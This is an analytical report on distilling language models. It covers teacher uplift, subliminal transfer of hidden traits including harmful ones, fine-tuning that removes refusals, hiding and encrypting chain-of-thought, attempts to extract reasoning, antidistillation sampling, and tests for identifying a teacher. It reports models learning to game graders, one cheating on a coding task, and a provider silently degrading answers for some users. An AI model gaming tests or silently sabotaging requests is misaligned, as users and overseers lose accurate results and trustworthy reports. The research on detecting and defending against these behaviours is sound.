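In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert argues that the teacher's share of a model's final performance is shrinking, because developers now get much more of that performance from reinforcement learning than they used to. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as a type of physics problem on which US models are far ahead. In his earlier Interconnects commentary, he called the benefits "very jagged", with the largest gains going to developers who have no training pipeline of their own for a skill. These are an experienced researcher's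 judgements, but they agree with the experiments.

### How much computing a teacher saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which CNAS cites, tries to express the gain as a saving in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI reinterpreted the scores that DeepSeek had published for its Qwen students and did not train any models itself.

Epoch AI found that distillation from R1 was worth several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude more on MATH. It notes that the difference between the tests is a reason for caution. DeepSeek's experiment suggests another reason. Reinforcement learning without a teacher took Qwen2.5-32B to 91.6% on MATH-500, so much of the apparent saving on that kind of test comes from training a model to reason at all, which doesn't require somebody else's model.

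For broader evidence, Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other parts of the training recipe also contributed, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit for distillation. Overall, it guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills, but not by enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

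DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's students on generated text, not on full token probabilities as one of the paper's footnotes states. This makes the result more relevant to closed models, because their customers can also collect generated text.

Fine-tuning takes very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens require about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations for a student with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about 2,000 times as many. The student also needs a pretrained base model, but anyone can download one.

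A student's size still limits what it can learn. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

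In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. A student trained on its number lists picked up some of this harmful behavior, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start. The teacher acquires its trait when its weights change slightly, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ its size. Let $J_x$ be the matrix describing how the model's output on an input $x$ responds to small changes in the weights. On that input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $\varepsilon J_x v$.

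The student now takes one training step to bring its own output on $x$ closer to the teacher's. If the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, the step goes in the direction $u = \varepsilon J_x^{\top} J_x v$, and

$$v \cdot u = \varepsilon\, \lVert J_x v \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and usually points at least slightly towards it. This holds whether the input $x$ is a list of numbers or anything else, because the argument doesn't depend on what $x$ means.

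The argument requires both models to start from $\theta_0$. If the student has different weights, the same change in output corresponds to a different change in weights, and $v \cdot u$ can be negative. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally failed to pass between different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, but did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. The theorem covers only one small step by a student that sees the teacher's whole output, so it can't predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary fine-tuning on text.

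This greatly limits how far the finding applies to students of closed models. A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers doesn't start from Claude's weights, so there is little reason to expect Claude's hidden preferences to pass through unrelated text. Teacher and student can more easily share starting weights when the models are open-weight. QwQ-32B, for example, was built on Qwen2.5-32B, and anyone can fine-tune another copy of Qwen2.5-32B on QwQ-32B's outputs. Traits that show in the text can pass to a student without shared weights, as ChatGPT's frequent use of lists did to LLaMA.

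Later work has found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new tasks in which animal preferences passed to students fine-tuned from one base model. A task based on names transmitted preferences for all nine animals tested, but a summarization task gave erratic results, transmitting a preference for whales almost completely and one for giraffes not at all. The paper also cites a finding that the trait appears only if the training and testing prompts share some context.

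*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) looks for changes in traits other than the one the teacher was given. It finds that traits form clusters, so a teacher's preference for one thing can make the student more likely to favour a related one, though not necessarily in most of its answers. A developer who checks only for the teacher's known trait could miss such a change.

### Whether safeguards are lost

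The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. A student's lack of safeguards would be a failure of imitation only if it was trained on the teacher's refusals and didn't learn from them. Its developer might instead never have collected any refusals, or somebody might have trained the safeguards away later.

Gudibande and colleagues found some evidence against that first explanation. They tested their students on prompts that tend to draw toxic text out of a language model. The students produced less toxic text than the original models, and less still as they trained on more ChatGPT data, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The training data was a broad collection of conversations in which ChatGPT sometimes refused. However, the test used an automatic toxicity score, and it is weak evidence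 of whether a modern student would help with a cyberattack.

Many distillation datasets contain few refusals because their developers want mathematics and code. DeepSeek also generated the reasoning examples for its small students before R1's final round of reinforcement learning, which used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts. The students therefore could not have imitated any refusals R1 learned in that round, and DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning of their own.

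Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken safeguards that the student already has. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, on Alpaca's OpenAI-written data. The share of harmful instructions that the model followed rose from under 1% to about 16%. Fine-tuning on human-written instructions from the Dolly dataset raised it to about 19%. The damage therefore came from further training on ordinary instructions, and it made little difference whether a teacher model had written the data.

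Removing safeguards deliberately is even easier. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples is enough to undo most of its refusals. Anyone with the weights can do this, whether or not the model was distilled. A distilled model released with open weights is more vulnerable to this than its closed teacher mainly because its weights are public.

Some of a teacher's safeguards are outside its weights, in software that runs beside it on the provider's servers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of plain test questions and to 85.9% of versions reworded to get round its safeguards. Adding a separate risk control system reduced the second figure to 4.3%. A student can imitate the teacher's refusals but not this software, so the student's developer would have to build their own.

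The Forum's warning is therefore right about many students, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with distillation. Showing that distillation itself does the damage would require comparing a student with a copy of the same model trained on equally harmless human-written text. Qi and colleagues' two datasets roughly allow this comparison, but no comparable experiment has settled the question for current closed teachers and requests involving serious misuse.

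### Habits from the teacher's reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves as well as what it can do. R1-Zero, for example, learned to write at length and to check its own work. A student can pick up at least some of this behavior through imitation alone. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, the student wrote much longer answers than the models trained directly with reinforcement learning, and it wrote more on hard problems than on easy ones, though it had never earned a reward for either.

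The s1 student picked up its teacher's habits less completely. It scored higher when the researchers made it continue, so it had sometimes stopped too early. When they made it continue too many times, it fell into repetitive loops.

It is less clear whether a student inherits persistence in agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps and has to recover when something fails. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) shows that a student can learn to do agent tasks by imitation. A student that learned from a teacher's actions and visible reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, compared with 33.6% without the reasoning. But these success rates don't show whether the student kept trying after a setback or made fewer mistakes.

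Persistence might transfer badly because fine-tuning covers only the situations that the teacher got into. A weaker student makes different mistakes and has no examples of how to recover from them, whereas in reinforcement learning it would practise on its own mistakes. But long transcripts from a persistent teacher contain many failed attempts followed by new ones, and a student could learn that pattern as R1's students learned to recheck their arithmetic.

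Gaming tests is a more worrying habit. A coding model can earn reward by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers, without solving the problem. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn this kind of behaviour by imitation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and several other models on about 1,000 answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, and the models went on to exploit graders in new tasks. But the researchers had produced those examples on purpose, so the result doesn't show how much of the habit a student would pick up from ordinary transcripts of a teacher that cheats only occasionally.

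The usual filter, which keeps only code that passes its tests, would not necessarily help, because it discards honest failures and keeps successful cheating.

A direct experiment would need two teachers made from the same base model, only one of them trained with reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Researchers would collect equally successful transcripts from both teachers and fine-tune a separate copy of an unrelated student on each set. They would then give the students tasks with no honest solution and count how often each one kept trying, gave up or tampered with the tests. The published comparisons of imitation with reinforcement learning measure accuracy rather than these behaviors.

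## Hiding or altering the chain of thought

The largest gains in the distillation experiments came from training on reasoning traces, so a developer can make distillation less effective by hiding them. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model. Google and Anthropic showed their models' reasoning for a while and then stopped.

### From o1 to encrypted reasoning

OpenAI launched o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article on the launch, noted that users couldn't see the reasoning steps, only a summary written by a model. OpenAI's announcement cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for hiding the steps. Monitoring works only if the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning, so OpenAI said it would not train the chain of thought to comply with its content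 policies. It also didn't want to show users text that lacked this training.

Some readers suspected that the commercial reason was the real one. They pointed out that the same announcement described teaching o1 to reason about OpenAI's policies in its chain of thought. That is compatible with the monitoring argument, since a developer can teach a model to consult rules without penalizing whatever else it writes. But the monitoring argument only explains why OpenAI wouldn't show raw reasoning to everybody by default, while competition explains why even a paying API customer couldn't ask for it. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, more or less confirmed the commercial motive on Reddit in January 2025, when he told users that OpenAI wanted to show more but that showing everything would lead to distillation by competitors.

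DeepSeek had just released R1 with its reasoning fully visible. It could hardly have hidden the reasoning, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read every token it generates.

Google also showed its models' reasoning at first, which is how Muennighoff and colleagues got the traces for s1. In May 2025 Google replaced the raw text with summaries, and developers who had used the raw text to debug their prompts complained.

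Anthropic also hid the chain of thought, but more gradually. When it introduced visible reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it encrypted only passages that its safety systems had flagged, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. A few months later, it introduced summaries of the reasoning with the Claude 4 models. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary by default. Newer models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary.

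API customers receive the full reasoning, but in encrypted form, as the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in his blog post *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, and the customer's program sends the whole conversation back with each request. The customer therefore stores a record that only the provider can read. Outsiders have still sometimes recovered hidden reasoning or produced usable approximations of it.

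### What full traces add

The Frontier Model Forum calls chains of thought a prime target for distillation because they show how a model reaches its output. Until autumn 2026, there was little public evidence of how much a student model loses when it is trained on summaries instead of full chains of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI then each published a comparison. Both companies were defending restrictions that their customers disliked, so they had an interest in finding a large difference.

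*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher and tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a proposed fix has to pass tests. Students trained on the full traces scored 80.4%, and students trained on summaries scored 71.8%, equivalent to solving 402 and 359 problems. The difference is larger than chance would normally produce on a test of this size. It is about the same as the improvement in Anthropic's best model between May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5%, and November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%.

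OpenAI published its comparison on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The fullest account of the numbers is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A teacher model at the level of GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users see and another on the full reasoning, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. The reasoning budget is the amount of text the student could write, counted in weighted tokens.

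| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget | Summaries (%) | Full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

With the largest token budget, students trained on full traces did better than those trained on summaries on both tests at both stages. With the small budget, students trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. This is probably because full traces teach a student to reason at length, so it reaches the token limit before finishing, while summaries teach it to be brief. Full traces are therefore most useful to a developer who can also let its model write hundreds of thousands of tokens per problem.

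Although the teacher had done only permitted defensive work, training on its full traces made the student better at exploiting flaws than training on the summaries did. OpenAI infers that a large enough collection of such traces can give a student skills beyond the tasks in the collection. That seems right for security, where finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. The experiment used one student and one training procedure, and OpenAI says it will try others.

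### What summaries and answers still teach

After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's summary student scored 73% as high as the full-trace student on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. It is unclear how much of that performance came from the summaries, because the student may already have had some of the ability and the reinforcement learning certainly added more. Separating these effects would require scores for the starting model and for a copy given only the reinforcement learning, and 日本時事新聞 reports neither.

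On SEC-bench Pro, the summary student scored only 1.5% after fine-tuning, then gained 29 points from reinforcement learning. The pass@k calculation predicts this pattern, because imitation makes success just likely enough for reinforcement learning to find it. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between the two students on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. It is therefore unclear whether a developer with plenty of computing power could make up for the missing traces by training longer.

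In agent tasks, replacing the chain of thought with a summary still leaves much of the teacher's work visible. When Claude repairs a program for a customer, the customer sees which files it opened, what commands it ran, how it changed the code and whether the tests passed. A student can learn a great deal from these steps without the reasoning behind them. In the WebArena experiment, leaving out the teacher's reasoning reduced the student's successes by only about a fifth.

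When a problem needs long thought before a single answer, however, the visible output is a tidy solution, and the false starts, expressions of doubt and corrections are all hidden. R1-Zero developed these behaviors from reinforcement learning alone, so a student model can acquire them without seeing examples, but only if it can already solve some of the problems.

Hiding the reasoning also does not stop a developer from using Claude for prompts, data selection or grading. Losing the most valuable kind of training text is a real setback, but the developer keeps everything else and would not have to stop.

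### The protections of autumn 2026

The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported since February showed that withholding the chain of thought was not enough by itself, and both companies added protections in the autumn.

OpenAI trained its models to recognize and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, and it runs classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) on each request and its output. It also ties the encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. To find coordinated campaigns, it looks for links between accounts and closes whole groups at once. According to 日本時事新聞, it closes from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and closures increased sharply over the summer.

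OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect on the same day as the report. It explicitly bans extracting protected reasoning, and bans using OpenAI's models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace them. It also applies to people who do this for someone else without training a model themselves.

To test the technical protections, OpenAI had six AI models try to extract reasoning. They saw only what an outside user would see and adapted their approach to the replies they got. Their average success rates were as follows:

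| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original protections (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, new protections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9 | 0.9 |

The two columns differ in both the model and the protections, so the protections may not be the only cause of the fall. OpenAI has begun to apply some of these protections to GPT-6 Astra, and retesting that model would show their effect without a change of model.

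The two-day burst in July consisted of 16,000 prompts. If each had been an independent attempt, the burst would have produced about 8,600 traces at the old success rate and 32 at the new rate of 0.2%. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 traces for s1, so 32 would be of little use. But a distiller could get 1,000 with half a million attempts, fewer than the number of exchanges that Anthropic says Alibaba made on an average day. The low success rate would then matter mainly because it forces the distiller to send far more prompts, which gives the account investigators a better chance of detecting the activity. The test also can't measure attacks that none of the six models produced, and the July operators had succeeded with a method that OpenAI called novel.

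Anthropic instead measured how much data distillers harvest. It estimates that its new methods have reduced this amount by 90 to 99%, and calls this "early evidence". A Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a narrower claim, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". 日本時事新聞 adds that the figure is for Anthropic's own platform. If so, it leaves out customers who use Claude through Amazon or another cloud company.

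This figure measures real traffic, which makes it more relevant than a laboratory test, but it counts only the distillation that Anthropic recognizes. It would have fallen in the same way if distillers had switched to buying transcripts from data vendors or had learned to look more like ordinary customers. They might also have stopped trying to get the reasoning and trained on summaries instead, which, on Anthropic's own evidence, would still have produced a student that scores 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

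Even if the 99% fall is genuine, it could reduce a student's ability by much less than 99%, because the value of additional examples drops quickly, as it did for s1. A developer collecting millions of traces could lose nearly all of them and still have enough for a useful round of fine-tuning. The fall would hurt more if the developer needed new traces for each skill or each version of the teacher. Neither company has shown that the new protections made a competitor's model worse or slowed its improvement.

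### Making traces that teach badly

A provider could show a version of its model's reasoning that is useful to read but harmful to train on, instead of hiding the reasoning. If this worked, customers could see reasoning traces again.

The difficulty is to know which tokens would harm a student that the provider has never seen. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, use a stand-in, a small proxy student with known weights $\phi$. Let $\ell(\phi)$ be the proxy's loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as a large set of mathematics problems. Suppose the proxy trained for one small step, of size $\eta$, on a candidate next token $v$. Its loss on the task would change by about

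$$\eta\,\nabla \ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q_\phi$ is the proxy's probabilities. If this number is positive, learning the token makes the proxy worse at the task.

Computing the number separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the same product also gives the rate at which the proxy's log probability for $v$ rises as its weights move in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\phi)$, the direction that makes it worse. The provider can therefore make two copies of the proxy in advance, one moved a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction and one moved the opposite way, and compare what they predict:

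$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log q_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q_{\phi-\epsilon g}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{2\epsilon}$$

A token scores high if the worsened copy finds it likelier than the improved copy does. Running the two small models once gives the score for every possible next token. The teacher then picks token $v$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

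Here $p$ is the teacher's usual probability, $\tau$ is the temperature (a higher value makes the choice more random), and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the teacher favours harmful tokens, and at zero the rule is ordinary sampling. For example, if $\tau = 1$ and the teacher would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a bonus $\lambda\hat\Delta$ of 0 for the first word and 1 for the second raises the second word's probability to 64%. The same bonus changes very little when the teacher is nearly certain of the next word, so its answers can stay mostly correct.

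Savani and colleagues used a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model with seven billion weights as the teacher, a smaller Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model with three billion weights as the student. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary output scored 52%. With antidistillation sampling, the student's score fell to as low as 40%, while the teacher lost about four points. When they instead made the teacher's sampling more random, until it lost the same four points, the student still scored around 52%, so the damage came from the choice of tokens, not simply from worse text. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a provider won't know what model a distiller is training.

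Losing four points is still a lot for a commercial provider, whose customers often choose between models that differ by less. The student in this test was also only fine-tuned. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation defences break easily when the student is then trained with reinforcement learning, as a serious competitor's would be.

The altered text is also noticeable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace from antidistillation sampling in which a word problem turns into ungrammatical repetition of the word "fiber". Another method, DOGe, fine-tunes the teacher's last layer and produces passages that look plausible until one tries to follow them. A distiller can filter out such traces, and an honest customer who sees them will think the model is broken.

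Hartman and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a contest in which the provider may choose only alterations that are hard to detect, and the distiller then picks the best training method for what it receives. Their method, TARS, deletes a few whole sentences and leaves the rest unchanged. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. To find them, it uses the parts of the teacher's network that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by how much of this attention it gets from later ones. It first removes sentences about uncertainty, planning and checking, because they steer the reasoning without adding facts or calculations. TARS deletes sentences only after the teacher has finished, so the final answer doesn't change, and it needs no proxy student.

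The method depends on students learning the teacher's anchors, and the evidence that they do is modest. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the teacher's and student's sentence rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after, so most of the agreement already existed. Hartman and colleagues do report that, across two teachers and four small students, training on the shortened traces consistently made students worse. But the sentences that TARS deletes first are much like the "wait" and "check" passages that R1-Zero developed through reinforcement learning without a teacher. A developer using reinforcement learning might therefore restore such passages without noticing they were missing.

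Other work that Hartman and colleagues cite finds that the effect of such defences varies with the task, the amount of data and the number of queries the distiller can afford. No major provider has said that it alters its reasoning in this way. A provider could also rewrite traces to leave a recognizable mark in the student, which helps to detect distillation afterwards without necessarily making the student worse.

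### Who bears the costs

Hiding the chain of thought affects paying customers most directly. Anthropic charges for all of Claude's reasoning, even when the customer receives only a short summary or an empty field. The number of tokens billed therefore doesn't match the text received, and the customer can't check it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that developers need the full reasoning. Many now run agents for long periods without supervision, and strange reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. O'Shei admits that the chain of thought isn't always reliable, but thinks bad runs last longer when developers can't see it.

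The companies reply that customers still benefit from the reasoning through better answers. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas and that omitting the summaries makes responses start sooner. This is a fair answer for someone who wants a working program or a translated letter, but less satisfactory for someone trying to find out why an agent deleted a file, because a different model writes the summary and selects what to include. Hartman and colleagues cite research showing that summaries of reasoning can introduce false statements and blur key steps.

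Developers also have to rebuild software that worked. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newest models the API checks whether earlier parts of a conversation have come back unchanged. If they haven't, the request fails or Claude continues without its earlier reasoning. This affects many honest programs, which shorten old messages to save money, add reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task. It also affects programs that remove a password or a customer's personal details from the history. For those cases, the page tells developers to delete all the reasoning after the point where the secret first appeared. OpenAI's new models also discard reasoning when the history changes, and may then use more tokens, take longer and give worse answers.

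Anthropic responded by phasing in the change. On several models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, the group in which the company sees the most abuse, while on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. Both companies offer their own tools for shortening conversations without losing the reasoning. Anthropic also points out that leaving the history unchanged lets it reuse earlier processing, which makes requests cheaper. Established developers are doing this work to solve someone else's problem, though most can probably adapt in days or weeks.

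Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. A person asking occasional questions would rarely be affected, but an agent may make 100 requests in one job. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were random. In practice, the errors are likely to affect the same people repeatedly, such as those who study how models reason. Anthropic acknowledges that it also charges for blocked requests. OpenAI says it trained its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation, but it doesn't report a rate of wrong blocks, so outsiders can't tell whether the fall to 0.2% came with more refusals of legitimate requests.

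It also matters whether a provider restricts requests openly, because a customer who is openly refused can at least appeal or go elsewhere. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user, according to the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. A separate safeguard quietly made the model less capable for people developing frontier language models. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that critics called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologized within days. (The same article dates Fable's public release to 9 June, three weeks before the date Moonshot's Randy Xia used to argue that his company had had only 15 days to distill it.) Antidistillation sampling would invite the same complaint,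 since it works by giving people worse text without telling them.

Hiding the chain of thought deprives outside researchers of one way to check whether a model is behaving well. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a reasoning model whose chain of thought revealed that it had cheated on a programming task. OpenAI's staff could find this because they had the raw text, but independent researchers studying closed models have to rely on summaries or on what the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI's argument from 2024 partly answers this concern, because a company that shows raw reasoning to millions of customers will be tempted to train it to look presentable, which would make it less useful for monitoring. But that is a reason to keep the reasoning from the public, and a company could still show it to a few researchers under confidentiality agreements.

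Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Hiding the chain of thought is meant to prevent misuse, but it also makes unauthorized distillation harder to prove, because an investigator who can't see the teacher's reasoning has less to compare with a suspected student.

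## Tests that look for a teacher in a released model

Anyone can send prompts to a released model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also compute the probability it assigns to a given text. Researchers use this access to look for signs of a teacher in the student, without account records, training files or a watermark. The best tests identify the right teacher almost every time in cases where the teacher is already known. They are much less reliable when the teacher's reasoning is hidden, as it is with the closed models in the current accusations.

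### Models that give the wrong name

DeepSeek's V3 sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, but such mistakes are common and don't prove that one model was trained on another's outputs. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found them in seven of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts meant to make models misidentify themselves, found that most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

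Distillation is a poor explanation for some of these mistakes. GPT-4 has called itself GPT-3, and Google's Gemini-Pro has said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin. A language model's only information about who made it comes from its training text. If the developer hasn't trained it to give its own name, it gives the most likely answer, and web pages in which an AI model introduces itself are very often about ChatGPT.

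When iFlytek's Spark model seemed to say that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to OpenAI's developer site, the Chinese company blamed datasets that many developers share. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it no longer made the mistake. A developer can use a little fine-tuning to correct how its model identifies itself, so a model that names its developer correctly may still have been distilled from another model.

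Li and colleagues concluded that the wrong names came from hallucination rather than copying, because the confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence that nobody was reselling ChatGPT under another name, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers would also differ from ChatGPT.

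### Recognizable style

A model's writing style is harder to change than its name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Classifiers still scored about 89% when trained on answers with the words shuffled, and about 91% when trained on another model's paraphrases of the answers.

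Student models pick up their teacher's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same public set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Training on the same data can therefore make unrelated models write alike, whether their developers queried OpenAI's models or downloaded the same public dataset.

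In another experiment, Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training and checked which of the other models the omitted model's answers resembled. The classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. This doesn't establish that Grok was trained on ChatGPT's answers, because the classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on. Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. The classifier labelled 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers as coming from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a large amount of AI-written text, but Phi-4 is far more likely to have learned from OpenAI's models than the other way round.

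Similar training can also produce similar habits. If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is true, an investigator would be wrong to treat that model's use of "wait" and its self-checking as signs of o1's influence.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on text from five open models and tried several methods of matching each student to its teacher. Measuring the similarity of the texts worked hardly better than chance, as did picking the teacher that assigned the highest probability to a student's text. Gemma even assigned low probabilities to summaries from its own student.

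Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old dog barked" becomes "article, adjective, noun, verb", and looked for four-word patterns typical of each teacher. This method identified the right teacher about 50 to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. It is useful for research but makes far too many errors to support an accusation.

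### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ask which teacher's text a model has become better at predicting. OpenAI employs one of the authors and partly funded the work. Their method needs a reference, which is a version of the suspect from before the suspected distillation. The auditor sends public mathematics questions to every candidate teacher and collects the responses. The auditor then computes the suspect's and the reference's loss on each response, using the same average negative log probability that fine-tuning minimizes. If $y$ is a candidate's response to a question $x$, $\ell_S$ the suspect's loss and $\ell_R$ the reference's, the score is

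$$f(x,y) = \ell_R(y \mid x) - \ell_S(y \mid x)$$

The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the reference's corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. For example, the suspect's loss might be 0.6 on Llama's tidy answers and 0.9 on R1's long reasoning, which alone would suggest that Llama was the teacher. But if the reference's losses were 0.65 and 1.4, the suspect's loss is lower than the reference's by only 0.05 on Llama's text and by 0.5 on R1's, so R1 is the more likely teacher.

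Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on 19 small students they had trained themselves. It identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. When they used the suspect's raw loss without the reference, they never identified the right teacher for students of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, or Qwen3-8B.

They then tried seven models that other people had trained on R1's outputs. Six were DeepSeek's own distilled models, and the other was s1.1-32B, a later version of s1. The method picked R1 as the teacher of all seven from ten candidates, which included three Claude models, o1 and o3. This is impressive because the auditors didn't know which prompts DeepSeek had used. But all seven models had the same teacher, whose reasoning is public.

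The method is also very sensitive. In one experiment it identified each of three teachers after the student had trained on 32 examples. A positive result therefore doesn't show that a teacher contributed much to the student's ability. It also doesn't show how the text reached the developer.

Naming the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether a model had one. To decide, Rawat and colleagues require the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold on two sets of questions. A threshold chosen on their own student models gave the right decision in only 15 of 28 trials on outside models. When they instead set it using six of the seven R1 students and tested the one left out, repeating this for each student, it was right in 26 of 28. The full test, which also checks for statistical significance, detected R1 in six of the seven students and produced no false positives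 when they removed R1 from the list of candidates.

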